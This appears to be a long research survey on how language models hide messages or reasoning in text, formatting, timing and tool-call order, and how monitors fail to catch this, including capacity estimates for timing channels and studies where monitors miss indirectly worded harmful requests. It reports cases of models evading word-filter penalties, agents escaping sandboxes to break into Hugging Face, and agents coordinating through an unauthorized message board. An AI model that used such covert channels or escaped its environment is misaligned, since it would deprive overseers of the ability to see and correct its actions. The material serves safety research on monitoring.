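The result depends on the task the auditor chooses. The cipher in the first test left numerals unchanged, so when the researchers kept the numbers in the reasoning as numerals, the sentinel could still use them, and the gap for solving the problems stayed near zero. For the same texts, the gap was large when the task was to find remarks showing the model knew it was being tested.

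Anwar and colleagues proved that this problem can't be eliminated. For any finite list of tasks, some possible hidden message produces a gap only on a task outside the list. A longer list still helps, because fewer messages can go undetected on every task in it.

A test can also miss a hidden message if it runs before the receiver can use it. Suppose a hidden bit indicates only whether the right answer matches a coin flip that the receiver will see later. Until then, the bit is useless even to a reader with the key, so the gap is zero. Once the receiver sees the flip, the bit reveals the answer. Similarly, an agent might receive a message that becomes useful only once it has web access or knows that a test is over.

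A model could also do badly on purpose, but it would have to lower its score enough to match the sentinel's without making the drop conspicuous. This is harder if it doesn't know which sentinel the auditor is using. The measured gap can also be wrong without deliberate underperformance. It will be too large if the auditor's instructions don't get the sentinel to perform as well as it can, and too small if they don't get the receiver to.

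A positive gap can appear even when nothing is hidden, because a weak sentinel may fail to follow open reasoning that a stronger receiver understands. Testing several sentinels, including some at least as capable as the receiver, makes this explanation less likely.

Unlike the classical definition, the gap depends on how useful the hidden content is, not its size in bits. One bit that decides whether an attack goes ahead can produce a large gap. A *watermark*, a statistical mark that lets a company recognize text from its own model, may produce none because it doesn't help with the task. Prioritizing usefulness makes sense for safety, provided the auditor has thought of the right tasks.

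### Hidden, unreadable, private or absent

A monitor may fail to follow a model's reasoning for several reasons, and only some involve steganography.

| What the model does | What the monitor sees | Likely normalized gap |
|---|---|---|
| Hides a message in ordinary text | Sensible text with an apparently complete meaning | High, if the task depends on the message |
| Writes openly unreadable text | A cipher, gibberish or an unfamiliar language | High, if only the model can use it |
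| Uses private shorthand | Familiar words in unfamiliar senses, or missing steps | Anywhere from low to high |
| Leaves its reasoning unwritten | No trace of the missing steps | Zero for those steps |

When text is openly unreadable, a monitor can detect that it is missing something, and an operator can block the output or investigate. Steganography gives no such warning. The gap alone doesn't distinguish the two, and most of the validation used ciphers or codewords that a classical warden would have noticed at once. Those tests support the gap as a measure of private usefulness. To show that a message is hidden in the prisoners' sense, a researcher also has to show that the text passes as ordinary.

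Private shorthand can develop without any intent to hide something, much as colleagues come to use abbreviations that outsiders don't understand. A monitor may learn the shorthand if it sees enough examples, which should narrow the gap. The strange wording in o3's reasoning could be such shorthand, an encoding, or neither, and the wording alone isn't enough to tell which.

Unwritten reasoning is different because the text contains nothing to decode, even for a monitor with every key and codebook.

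## What have language models been shown to hide in text?

Cryptographic proofs show that ordinary text can hold hidden messages, but they don't show that a language model can put them there by itself. In most experiments, researchers either instruct a model to hide something, which measures its ability, or train it under a penalty that hiding would avoid, which shows how hiding could arise by accident. A few studies look for hidden content that nobody asked for.

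### Hiding a short message

*Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* (Zolkowski, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, 2025) found that leading models could not hide even short messages from a monitor under normal conditions. The models could succeed if they had an unmonitored scratchpad and could agree on an encoding beforehand.

Karpov (2026), in *NEST*, tested 28 models, from old ones to the leading ones of the time. Each model had to answer an everyday question, such as when to drink coffee, while recording its work on an unrelated task in the same text. The hidden tasks came from four sets: arithmetic, school mathematics problems, finding a robot's position in a maze, and counting. Karpov used three main measures:

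- *Monitor evasion* is whether another copy of the same model fails to detect the hidden content.
- *Encoding fidelity* is how closely the content that a program extracts from the text matches what the model was supposed to hide.
- *Hidden-task accuracy* is whether the hidden answer is right.

The formula for encoding fidelity is

fidelity = 1 − d / n, or 0 if that is negative

where n is the length of the intended content and d is the number of single-character changes needed to correct the extracted version. If two of eight characters are wrong, fidelity is 0.75. A model can do well on one measure and badly on another, for example by encoding a wrong answer perfectly or by hiding a right one in text that the monitor finds suspicious.

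The counting task was the easiest because the model only had to hide a simple sequence of numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 was the best at short sequences.

| Digits to hide | Average share of numbers correct | Whole sequence correct |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 92% | 54% |
| 8 | 78% | 54% |
| 16 | 29% | 0% |
| 26 | 19% | 0% |

The two scores for four digits must use different standards. A four-digit sequence with a mistake has at most 75% of its digits right, so with 54% of sequences perfect, the average could not exceed 88.5%, yet the reported average is higher. Some responses must have contained every digit but failed the stricter test for another reason, such as extra characters. The 54% figure is therefore the better guide to whether a recipient would get the message intact.

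Newer GPT-5 models scored lower than GPT-4.1, partly because they refused more often. In six of 644 trials, GPT-5.2 refused to hide anything but then produced text containing part of the hidden sequence. A monitor should therefore not treat a refusal as proof that the rest of a response contains nothing hidden.

Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, got better results with newer models. They gave each of eight models ten values to hide, an encoding method and two worked examples. GPT-5-mini, as the monitor, rated each answer's suspiciousness from 1 to 10, and the researchers counted answers rated 3 or below as covert. Several combinations of model and method were both accurate and covert. This is consistent with the 2025 finding, because the researchers supplied the encoding that those earlier models had lacked.

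Language models can also learn to hide messages in text through training. *StegoBench* (2026) trained models on examples of 18 published methods for doing this. Training worked when a method relied on choosing individual tokens, and the evidence was strongest for methods based on word choice.

Models can sometimes decode each other's hidden messages without having agreed on a code. In *How does Fable 5.1 hide messages in images?*, Kezin, 13ryanC and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Fable 5.1 to hide 50 short messages in pictures that it drew by writing code. The model was free to choose its method, but it used the same basic approach in 33 of the 50 pictures. Loupia (2026) reports in a French news article, *Une IA d'Anthropic cache un message dans les étoiles*, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra decoded 44 of the 50. These were pictures, not prose, but the result supports the earlier point that a capable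 monitor could also guess such a code, although it may have to be told to look for one.

### Reasoning inside an unrelated answer

Hiding a known message is much easier than hidden reasoning, which requires the model to use the hidden text as a scratchpad. Suppose a model has to work out a ten-step calculation inside a soup recipe. At each step, it has to read the last hidden result, calculate the next one and hide that too, while writing a sensible recipe.

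Karpov found no successful hidden reasoning in 83 trials with arithmetic and school mathematics, using five models from Google, OpenAI and xAI. GPT-5.2 gave two correct answers, but its encoding did not work, so it had probably solved those problems internally. A later version of *NEST* covered 34 models and five datasets. It compared hidden reasoning with meaningless filler, which gives a model extra computation without letting it record intermediate steps. Filler worked better in every comparison.

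Schulz and colleagues examined why the combination is so hard. They turned off the models' ordinary chain of thought and had them hide a calculation in the visible answer, so that weak control over the chain of thought could not explain a failure. One hidden task was a shell game, in which a ball starts under one of five cups and the model must track it through a series of moves. A Transformer can follow only a limited number of moves without writing anything down, so if the notes hidden in the answer helped, a model should do better with them than when it answered immediately.

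None of the eight models did. They usually hid the first few positions correctly, but after that their accuracy fell to chance. Schulz and colleagues infer that the models worked out those first steps internally and then wrote down the results, which is only messaging. Schulz and colleagues also reran part of the 2025 evaluation by Zolkowski and colleagues, which had reported a small benefit from hidden reasoning, and concluded that the benefit probably had another cause.

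The researchers next tried two kinds of training. In *supervised fine-tuning*, a model learns from worked examples, which here were answers that already included the hidden calculation. In reinforcement learning, the model finds a successful approach by trial and error. The researchers compared hidden reasoning with messaging and with *encoded reasoning*, in which the model works in an unreadable format without trying to make it look innocent.

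| Method | Hidden message | Openly encoded reasoning | Hidden reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and examples | Accurate and covert for several models | Helped only GPT-5.5 | Helped none |
| Reinforcement learning | Near perfect in about 100 steps | Near perfect almost at once | 69% of values correct after 760 steps |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 95% correct in 300 to 2,100 steps | 95% correct within 200 steps | 95% correct in 900 to 10,200 steps in six of 11 cases, not reached in five |

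A model could reach about 69% by getting only the first two of the hidden task's five steps right and guessing the rest. Each step had two possible values, so this would average (2 + 3 × ½) / 5 = 70%. The trained model's results nearly fit this pattern, with the first value right and the values from the third onward close to chance.

Two of the five failures under supervised fine-tuning are less informative than the other three. The researchers stopped those two runs after only twice as much training as messaging had needed, but continued the other three to about ten times as much. Every successful run had needed at least 2.4 times as much, so the two shorter runs might have succeeded with more training. One of them was the only test of Inkling, the largest model in the comparison.

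Schulz and colleagues suggest that the model has to do too many things at once while producing a single token. Their experiments did not test this explanation directly, but it fits the results on *knapsack problems*, the only kind of visible task on which hidden reasoning worked well. In these problems, the model looks for the best set of items to pack within a weight limit, and it tries several combinations in its answer. The combinations it tries first hardly matter, so it can use those choices to record something else without making the answer worse.

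On this task, GPT-5.5 tracked a hidden value through 24 steps from instructions and examples alone. It gave the right final value 92% of the time, compared with 46% when it answered immediately and 50% for guessing. None of the other eight models tested could do this. Reinforcement learning brought a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B, to 100% accuracy on a nine-step version in about 20 training steps.

In that run, the researchers had rewarded every correctly hidden value, which ordinary training would not do, so they repeated it with a reward only for the right final answer. The smaller model stayed at chance, but Qwen3.5-397B, which is about 11 times as large, reached 100% by step 30. The model did not have to invent the encoding, because the prompt still described it, but it learned to use it without being rewarded for doing so.

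To check whether successful models used their hidden notes, Schulz and colleagues changed one of the values in them. A model that was calculating internally and only copying out the results should have returned to the correct values. No model did so past the first three or four steps. Some carried the error forward, and others produced values that fit neither the original value nor the altered one. The researchers consider this good but not conclusive evidence that the models used their notes, because the models had seen nothing like an altered record in training.

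Agent records contain many choices as arbitrary as those in the knapsack problem, such as the names of variables in a program. An agent might therefore be able to hide reasoning more easily in code than in an essay. But the hidden tasks in these experiments were far simpler than planning sabotage, and the researchers were trying to produce the behavior.

Some of the reassurance may also be temporary. Schulz and colleagues tested leading models only with instructions and examples, used their stronger methods on smaller models, and did not test GPT-6 Astra. A model that solves more of a problem internally, as Astra does, has less need for a hidden scratchpad. It could work out a harmful conclusion without writing anything and then hide only the result, which requires only the ability to pass a hidden message.

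Direct tests are also difficult to run on models that refuse. Claude models often refused to hide messages or reasoning, so Schulz and colleagues left them out of most of the prompting tests. In *Detecting Steganographic Reasoning Capability via Transfer Learning Effects* (December 2026), Shiromani and colleagues pursue an indirect test based on *transfer learning*, the effect that training on one task has on performance at another. They aim to find out whether a given model can hide reasoning in text, so that developers know how far to trust its written reasoning. Any such test is limited by the tasks and encodings it uses, since the knapsack results show that a model can fail with one kind of text and succeed with another.

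### Substitutes for penalized words

Developers may penalize reasoning that looks bad in the hope of stopping the behavior it describes. Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, a paper from the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, tested what models learn from such penalties. *Process supervision* means grading a model's reasoning as well as its answer. In simplified form, the reward was

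reward = score for the answer − penalty for forbidden words in the reasoning

The monitor was a program that searched the models' reasoning for an exact list of words and symbols. Nobody told the models to hide anything. They earned the most reward by continuing to reason about the task without using the listed terms.

In the first experiment, a model with 3 billion parameters multiplied numbers while the monitor penalized a list of terms for multiplication. The researchers lengthened the list twice, from one symbol to about 70 terms, and each time the model found a substitute that was not on it. In the second experiment, another copy of the model tracked whether a coin showed heads or tails after a series of flips. In the successful run, it replaced the two forbidden words with letters that had no obvious connection to them.

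The researchers tested whether the model relied on the substitute. They started its reasoning with the same substitute regardless of what the coin showed. Accuracy fell from 98% to about 55%, close to guessing, but stayed at 98% when they supplied an opening without a substitute. The model was therefore using the letters to track the coin.

The third experiment tested whether the habit would extend to words that the monitor had never penalized. A 7-billion-parameter model answered questions about what characters in a story knew or believed, and the monitor penalized it for naming certain characters. The model learned to refer to them in other ways and did the same with names that had not appeared in training. It began replacing these new names almost as soon as the penalties started, and its scores on the questions stayed roughly constant.

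Some of the replacements did not work as a code. In one published example, the model avoids a character's forbidden name by treating it as a typing error and answering about someone else. The researchers labeled these cases by hand and ran the test with fixed substitutes only on the coin task, so the evidence that the model depended on its replacements is weaker for the stories.

An ordinary formatting instruction influenced one of the model's strategies for evading the penalty. Early prompts asked for the final answer in lowercase, and the model began writing the characters' names in lowercase too, which got them past the monitor. The researchers removed the instruction from later runs.

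The experiments used small models (3 and 7 billion parameters), simple tasks, and a monitor that could not recognize even an obvious synonym. Only one of three runs of the coin experiment succeeded within six hours, despite extensive tuning. The model learned faster when the researchers suggested a code or added successful examples to its training, so the main obstacle seems to have been finding a code.

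Skaf and colleagues call the result steganographic because the monitor missed reasoning that the model needed. Most of it would not meet the prisoners' standard from the previous section, since a person would notice unexplained letters in a passage about coins and could probably work out their meaning. Schulz and colleagues classify it as encoded reasoning. The experiment still shows that word filters can mislead, because a developer who looked only at the falling penalty would conclude that the unwanted reasoning had gone.

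According to Schulz and colleagues, Mathew and colleagues showed in 2024 that hidden messaging can emerge when models train against a monitor. OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that penalizing a model's reasoning taught it to obscure its intention to cheat, but they did not show that the obscured text carried reasoning the model needed. In experiments so far, training pressure has produced hidden messages and coded reasoning, but models have concealed reasoning in text about something else only when researchers deliberately trained them to.

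### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described *subliminal learning*, in which a language model picks up a trait from training data that seems unrelated to the trait. In the usual experiment, a "teacher" model with some trait, such as a favorite animal, generates data such as lists of numbers. A "student" model trained on those lists comes to share the trait, although no animal appears in them.

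This effect doesn't require a secret message from teacher to student. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, got a similar effect with no teacher. They used nearly 20,000 lists from an ordinary random-number generator and estimated how training on each number would affect a small model's tendency to name a certain animal as its favorite. They then trained a fresh copy of the model on the same lists but excluded some of the numbers from what it learned to predict.

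| Llama-3.2-1B's favorite animal | Before training | After training without the 27% of numbers that most discouraged that animal |
|---|---|---|
| Elephant | 17% | 80% |
| Cat | 2% | 54% |
| Lion | 13% | 47% |
| Wolf | 4% | 45% |

Excluding the numbers that most increased an animal's rate cut that rate to about zero, while excluding numbers at random changed it little. The increase varied by animal. The rates for snake, dragon and orangutan rose only to between 6% and 8%, and the rate for polar bear barely changed.

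A plausible explanation is that each number nudges the model toward or away from elephants, and these nudges cancel out when the model trains on all the numbers. Removing the numbers that push one way leaves a net push the other way. Long and Paulo are unsure why the method works and describe their results as preliminary.

The random-number generator had no information about elephants to send. The preference came from the researchers' choice of which numbers to leave out, and the student's preference changed as a side effect of training, without the student decoding anything. In the usual experiment, the teacher's trait could likewise influence the numbers it produces without any plan to communicate. A person or model that only read the lists would learn nothing from them. The risk arises when developers use one model's output to train another.

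Filtering by meaning doesn't help here because the data contained no references to elephants. A list of suspicious numbers would not work well either, because the evidence is in how a particular model responds to the data. Long and Paulo found that the most influential numbers varied between models, and even between training runs of the same model with a different random seed or data order.

Filters can fail in a similar way when the data is openly related to the trait. *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation* (koghuashvili, 2026) used a teacher model that favored gambles and sometimes made excuses for choosing one when a rule required the safe option. Students trained on its reasoning and answers also learned to make such excuses. This could happen even when their training data contained only dilemmas in which either choice was allowed, so a filter for rule violations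 would have found nothing to remove. The teacher's reasoning about gambles was readable in the data, so this isn't subliminal learning, and a monitor looking for one-sided arguments might have noticed it.

### Looking for hidden reasoning that nobody requested

Paraphrasing can help researchers look for hidden reasoning without knowing the code. If a model stores information in its exact wording, rewriting the reasoning in other words should destroy that information and make the reasoning less useful. If the paraphrase works as well as the original, the useful content was probably in the ordinary meaning.

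The results so far are evidence against hidden reasoning. Karpov cites an experiment in which Fabien Roger trained Claude 3.7 to use paraphrased reasoning and found no sign that the original reasoning contained anything encoded. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues paraphrased between 20% and 100% of an older model's reasoning and also found no evidence of hidden content.

Paraphrasing can miss information stored in the order of the points or the choice of examples, because a paraphrase keeps both. Like the steganographic gap, the paraphrasing test detects only hidden content that helps with the chosen task. Karpov calls Roger's result weak evidence, and both experiments used models that are now old.

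No deployed model has been shown to hide messages in ordinary text without being instructed or trained to do so. Schulz and colleagues reported in September 2026 that nobody had yet observed steganographic reasoning in a production model.

Schulz and colleagues give three possible reasons for the absence of hidden reasoning. First, current training puts little direct pressure on models to hide their reasoning, although OpenAI has accidentally graded some of it. Second, models have had little control over what they write in their reasoning, as OpenAI found in March 2026, although Astra has much more control. Third, hidden reasoning may be hard to learn, which their experiments directly support, at least outside tasks like the knapsack problem.

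## What can formatting, length and timing carry?

Paraphrasing a model's text can destroy a message hidden in the wording, but it doesn't change when the model sent the text and may leave the length and layout much the same. Timing, length and layout can also carry information, and a log that keeps only the readable words leaves out most of these features.

### Lampson's confinement problem

The computer scientist Butler Lampson coined the term "covert channel" in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), where he asked how to run an untrusted program without letting it pass on the user's data. Suppose a company runs another firm's tax software on its payroll records. If the software gets the tax wrong, the company has the incorrect result as evidence, but it may never find out if the software secretly passes the records to its maker.

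Lampson showed that software can leak data to its maker even if it can't send messages or write files that the maker can read. The maker gets a copy of the bill for the service, and the amount could depend on the data. The software's demands on the computer could also depend on the data, and another program could detect them from changes in the machine's speed. This signal would be noisy, but suitable coding could still get some information through reliably, perhaps very slowly.

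Outsiders can learn something about the data from any effect they can observe whose probability depends on that data. Total isolation would prevent this, but Lampson considered it impractical because even ordinary requests to the operating system can leak information. For customers who can accept some leakage, he suggested limiting how much information a covert channel can carry, which takes fewer resources than closing it.

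AI agents raise the same problem because they have to use outside services to do their work. *AgenticOS* (2026) describes an operating system that forbids agents to send raw streams of data. The paper acknowledges that agents could still convey information through the timing and size of permitted requests, and through whether they make a request. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) notes that an agent can always leak one bit by choosing whether to send a message.

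Lampson distinguished covert channels from storage that one program can write to and another can read. According to Dineen and colleagues, OpenAI agents working on separate tasks in 2026 used such storage when they turned shared infrastructure into an unauthorized message board.

### What a readable log leaves out

The table lists features that a simplified log may discard, and who could still perceive them.

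| Feature | What the log may do | Who could still perceive it |
|---|---|---|
| Spacing | Merge repeated spaces and line breaks | A program or model that reads the raw text, and sometimes a person |
| Punctuation | Standardize quotation marks or repeated marks | An attentive reader, a program or a model |
| Markup, such as codes for headings or bold type | Remove the codes | A person sees their effect, while a program or model may read the codes themselves |
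| Characters that do not display | Drop them, or keep them without showing them | A program or model that reads the raw text, but not a person reading the page |
| Division into tokens | Join the tokens into ordinary text | Software that receives the tokens, and sometimes a network eavesdropper |
| Response length | Shorten the response | The reader, a network eavesdropper, or a developer who pays by the token |
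| Order of tool calls | Group the calls by type | A service that receives several of the calls |
| Delay between tool calls | Omit or round the times | The service that receives the calls, or a network eavesdropper |

Metere gives the example of a message that reads "Reset link sent." whether or not it contains invisible characters. Letters from different alphabets can also look identical. A person comparing two such messages on a screen would see no difference, but a program comparing the stored characters would detect one.

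Formatting can carry far more information than timing because a short visible message can contain a long run of characters that do not display. Formatting is also easier to check because the evidence is in the saved text, as long as the log preserves every character. Delays leave no trace in the text, so a monitor also needs accurate times to detect them.

The division into tokens is harder for a recipient to use. A word such as "tokenize" might be one token or two ("token" and "ize"), but the text is the same either way. If another model receives only the text, its own software divides it again, and the original division is lost. The recipient can recover the original division only if it gets the tokens themselves or can infer their boundaries, for instance from separate network messages.

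The order of tool calls can carry information only when several orders would be equally reasonable. Five independent calls can occur in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders, so their order can carry at most log₂(120), or about 6.9 bits. If each call needs the result of the one before, the order carries nothing. Similarly, the length of a response can carry at most three bits if it could fall into any of eight distinguishable ranges.

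### How much a delay could carry

If an agent can choose between two distinguishable delays before each tool call, each delay conveys at most one bit. The delays before 1,000 calls therefore convey at most 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, which is enough for about 125 characters of simple text.

Random delays in the network make the two waiting times harder to distinguish. If an observer misreads each delay with probability e, independently and equally often in both directions, the capacity per call is

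C = 1 + e × log₂(e) + (1 − e) × log₂(1 − e)

If the random delay follows a bell curve whose standard deviation equals the difference between the two waiting times, even the best observer will misread about 31% of the calls. The 1,000 calls can then carry only about 109 bits, or 14 bytes. At an error rate of 50%, the observer is guessing and the calls carry no information.

In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026) measured similar errors with real web agents, including Codex and OpenHands. A website offered each agent four references, only one of which fitted its confidential task. The researchers arranged the site so that the agent's choice affected one feature of its requests, then tried to infer the choice from that feature. Guessing would have been right 25% of the time.

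| What the website observed | Choices inferred correctly | Bits inferred incorrectly |
|---|---|---|
| Which page the agent requested | 93.8% | 3.6% |
| Whether the agent made a request | 89.6% | 6.2% |
| Number of requests | 73.5% | 16.8% |
| Order of requests | 67.9% | 20.4% |
| Amount of data transferred | 62.4% | 22.7% |
| Delay | 58.6% | 26.1% |

These figures cover only the trials that produced a signal. The amount of data produced one in 41.5% of trials. Delay was the least reliable feature, but it still conveyed some information.

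With an error rate of 26.1%, the formula gives about 0.17 bits per call, so 1,000 calls could carry about 172 bits, or 21 bytes. This is only an illustration, because the agents in the experiment had four possible delays and two would probably be easier to tell apart. The next table applies the same rate to several kinds of secret.

| Information conveyed | Size | Tool calls needed |
|---|---|---|
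| A yes or no, such as whether to carry out a plan | 1 bit | About 21 for 99% reliability |
| A random 12-character password | 79 bits | About 460 |
| An encryption key | 256 bits | About 1,500 |
| A page of 3,000 characters, uncompressed | 24,000 bits | About 140,000 |
| A model with 100 billion parameters, at 8 bits each | 800 billion bits | About 4.7 trillion |

At one call every ten seconds, sending the password would take about 77 minutes, the page 16 days and the model 1.5 million years. Timing is therefore a serious concern for short secrets and for coordination between agents, but not for the theft of a large model. These call counts, except the one for the single bit, assume nearly perfect error correction, so a real sender would need more calls, and more still if it also had to preserve its usual pattern of delays.

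Liang and colleagues found that page choices alone could reveal much more than a single selection. In a larger test, they reconstructed the main concepts in users' questions with an average F1 score of 0.89. F1 combines the share of concepts found with the share of guesses that were right, with a maximum of 1. Four existing defenses for agents lowered the score by less than 0.03, because they had no confidential text to detect in any request. A log of tool calls would show these choices, but each would look like ordinary browsing.

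### What encrypted chatbot traffic reveals

The best evidence that length and timing can reveal content comes from studies of network eavesdroppers. An eavesdropper can see the size and timing of each network message but not the encrypted words, which is almost the opposite of what a monitor sees when it reads a transcript.

Chatbots usually send a reply in pieces as the model generates it. The encryption they use preserves differences in size:

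size of encrypted message = size of original message + a constant

If each message contains one new token, the size of the message reveals the token's length in characters. For the sentence "I have an itchy rash.", the lengths could be 1, 5, 3, 6, 5 and 1, counting the space before each word as part of its token.

In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) showed how much an eavesdropper could learn from these token lengths. Many sentences fit the same sequence of lengths. Even when the rest of a sentence is known, there are nearly 800,000 ways to fill two blanks with a four-letter noun and a five-letter noun. To choose among the possible sentences, the researchers trained language models on pairs of token lengths and chatbot replies. One model reconstructed the opening sentence, and another reconstructed the later ones, using each sentence as context for the next.

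They tested the method on 10,000 GPT-4 replies and scored each reconstruction on how similar its meaning was to the original's, with 1 being a perfect match.

| Part of the reply | Similarity above 0.5 | Similarity above 0.9 | Every character correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| First segment, roughly a sentence | 54.5% | 28.9% | 13.8% |
| Whole reply | 38.0% | 5.5% | 0.3% |

The paper's headline figures, 29% of responses reconstructed and the topic inferred for 55%, are for the first segment only. The researchers counted any similarity above 0.5 as a success, a loose standard that matched a sentence about alcohol harming the liver with one about alcohol disrupting sleep. Still, an opening sentence often repeats the subject of a user's question, so even a rough reconstruction can expose a private concern.

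Weiss and colleagues found the weakness in services from OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and several other companies. Cloudflare, which also hosts AI models, responded by adding a random amount of text to each message to hide the token's length.

*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) tested whether an eavesdropper could recognize a topic without reconstructing any words. The two Microsoft researchers asked 28 models about the legality of money laundering in 100 phrasings, repeating each 100 times, and mixed in up to 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of the encrypted messages and tested them on phrasings left out of the training.

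The main score reaches 100% when a classifier ranks every target conversation above all the others. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97%. Size was usually more useful to the classifiers than timing. For Mistral Large, one type of classifier scored 100% using size alone and 64% using timing alone. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sent about 18 tokens at a time, timing was slightly more useful, with best scores of 83% for timing and 79% for size. Grouping tokens hides their individual lengths but leaves a pattern in the delays between groups.

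McDonald and Bar Or also considered a case where only about one conversation in 10,000 concerned the target topic. For 17 models, they projected that an eavesdropper could catch 5% to 20% of those conversations with no false alarms. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* announcement (2025) cautions that the amount and variety of test data limit this projection.

A classifier that raised no false alarms on all 11,716 unrelated questions could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as about 0.026%, or 2.6 false alarms in 10,000 conversations. If one of those conversations were on the target topic and the classifier had a 20% chance of catching it, more than nine in ten alarms could be false. The experiment also covered only one topic. It firmly establishes that size and timing contain information about the subject of a conversation, but the projected accuracy of mass surveillance is much less certain.

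OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI and Microsoft add random text of varying length to streamed responses, and Mistral uses a similar method. Some other companies declined to make changes or did not reply. iTnews, in *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics*, reported no sign that anyone had used the technique outside research.

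On GPT-4o mini hosted by Microsoft, the random text lowered the score from 97.5% to 92.9%. That still looks high, but Microsoft considers the remaining risk impractical to exploit. An earlier result for the same hosted model, with a score of 93.4%, helps explain why. If one case in 10,000 had been a target and the classifier had been set to catch 10% of the targets, only 2.3% of its alarms would have been correct.

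The fixes do not cover every application. *NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined seven common ways of deploying a chatbot and found full protection in only one. Many developers build on another company's model and can't easily change how it streams replies. The researchers identified the topics of medical and legal conversations with about 90% accuracy, assuming that the eavesdropper could use the same application to collect examples for comparison.

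Traffic can also reveal what a group of agents is doing. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) recorded agent teams working on ten kinds of task, such as fixing software or analyzing contracts. A classifier given only the encrypted traffic between the agents and their model identified the kind of task with a balanced accuracy of 85% to 86%, compared with 10% for guessing. Without message sizes, it still reached 54% to 59% using features such as timing and the pattern of exchanges.

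All the agents used the same small model on the researchers' own computers, so commercial services might give different results. But the finding suggests that times and message sizes can help a safety monitor as well as an eavesdropper. A log that omits them loses evidence about what the agents were doing, even if no agent is trying to hide anything.

### Leakage and deliberate signaling

The traffic studies measure unintended leakage. The models were answering questions or doing tasks, and the eavesdropper learned to recognize the patterns this produced in the traffic. Even in the experiment by Liang and colleagues, the website elicited the signal. None of this shows that a model chose a delay or a length to send a message.

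No published experiment appears to have tested whether a language model would start using timing, response length or the order of tool calls as a signal on its own. The closest work is *Whispering Agents* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which presents a protocol for agents that uses timing to start and acknowledge hidden exchanges. People designed that protocol, so it shows what software can do with agents' messages, not what a model would choose to do. Dineen and colleagues observed private signals between models, but those signals were in the wording of messages.

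Two models would have trouble discovering timing as a channel. A model doesn't directly control how fast a server produces its tokens, and a model that receives a message normally gets the text without its arrival time. However, an agent that can run programs may be able to control its delays and read timestamps. Length and order are easier to discover and use, because a model can influence both and another model can see them in an ordinary record.

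## What narrows the gap, and what does each remedy cost?

A company can narrow the gap by showing the monitor more of the output, restricting what the recipient gets, limiting the forms the output may take, or training the model to write more revealing text. Each remedy addresses a different loss, and most take away something users want.

### Showing the monitor more

Sometimes a monitor exists but nobody has switched it on. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's estimate that its current chain-of-thought monitor, which was not running at the time, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI made this estimate knowing what had happened.

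Monitors that read more usually cost more to run. A full agent record in the ledger experiment took about 30,000 tokens to read. One way to save money is to run a cheap check on everything and examine only suspicious cases closely. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system of this kind for the company's internal agents: probes on the model's internal signals, a model that reviews the activity, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and finally human review.

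Suppose a first check reads 2,000 tokens of each record and sends 5% of records for a full reading. The average cost is

2,000 + 0.05 × 30,000 = 3,500 tokens

Using a first check to choose which outputs to read in full takes about 12% as much work as reading everything. But if each stage catches 90% of the bad cases it receives, the two together catch only 81%, because the full reading doesn't include cases the first check missed.

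Delay matters most in live conversation. GPT-4o starts speaking in about a third of a second, so holding back two seconds of audio to judge its tone would make the wait about seven times as long. Showing a monitor more also exposes more private material, since an agent's full record may include the user's files and messages. An outside developer may not be able to show the monitor more, because companies such as Anthropic don't release the raw chain of thought.

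### Complete text, incomplete detection

Even a monitor that reads a complete text may react mainly to how openly the text states the harm. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) took 647 harmful requests from three public test sets and prepared indirect, direct and blunt versions of each, all with the same intent. Language models checked that the intent matched, and two people confirmed this on a sample.

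The model receiving the requests, Gemma-4-31B, answered 12 of them in blunt form, 71 in direct form and 340 in indirect form. A request counted as answered if the model complied at least once in eight attempts. The model refused the blunt version of 344 requests but answered a softer one. For 297 of these, two automated graders both judged at least one answer harmful, so the softer wording had not simply made the requests harmless.

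Karne then tested seven monitors. Four were text classifiers that read the whole request, and three used Gemma's internal signals. Karne set each to flag 1% of 10,000 ordinary requests. The table shows how often the monitors caught the indirect versions and how many of the 344 requests got past them in a form that Gemma answered.

| Monitor | Caught, if Gemma refused | Caught, if Gemma answered | Missed, out of 344 |
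|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 153 |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 270 |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% | 261 |

Every monitor did worse on the requests that Gemma answered, where a monitor is most needed. Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of all requests when they were phrased bluntly but only 15% when they were phrased indirectly, so a test using only blunt requests would have made it look excellent.

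Combining monitors barely helped, because they tended to miss the same requests. When Karne combined all seven monitors and kept false alarms at 1%, the combination missed 184 of the 344 requests, more than gpt-oss-safeguard missed alone.

To test whether bluntness itself affected the verdict, Karne changed Qwen3Guard's internal signals to resemble those for blunt wording, without changing the text of the request. The monitor then flagged 100% of the answered indirect requests, up from 26%. This was one intervention on one monitor, but it supports the explanation that the monitor treats explicit wording as a sign of harm.

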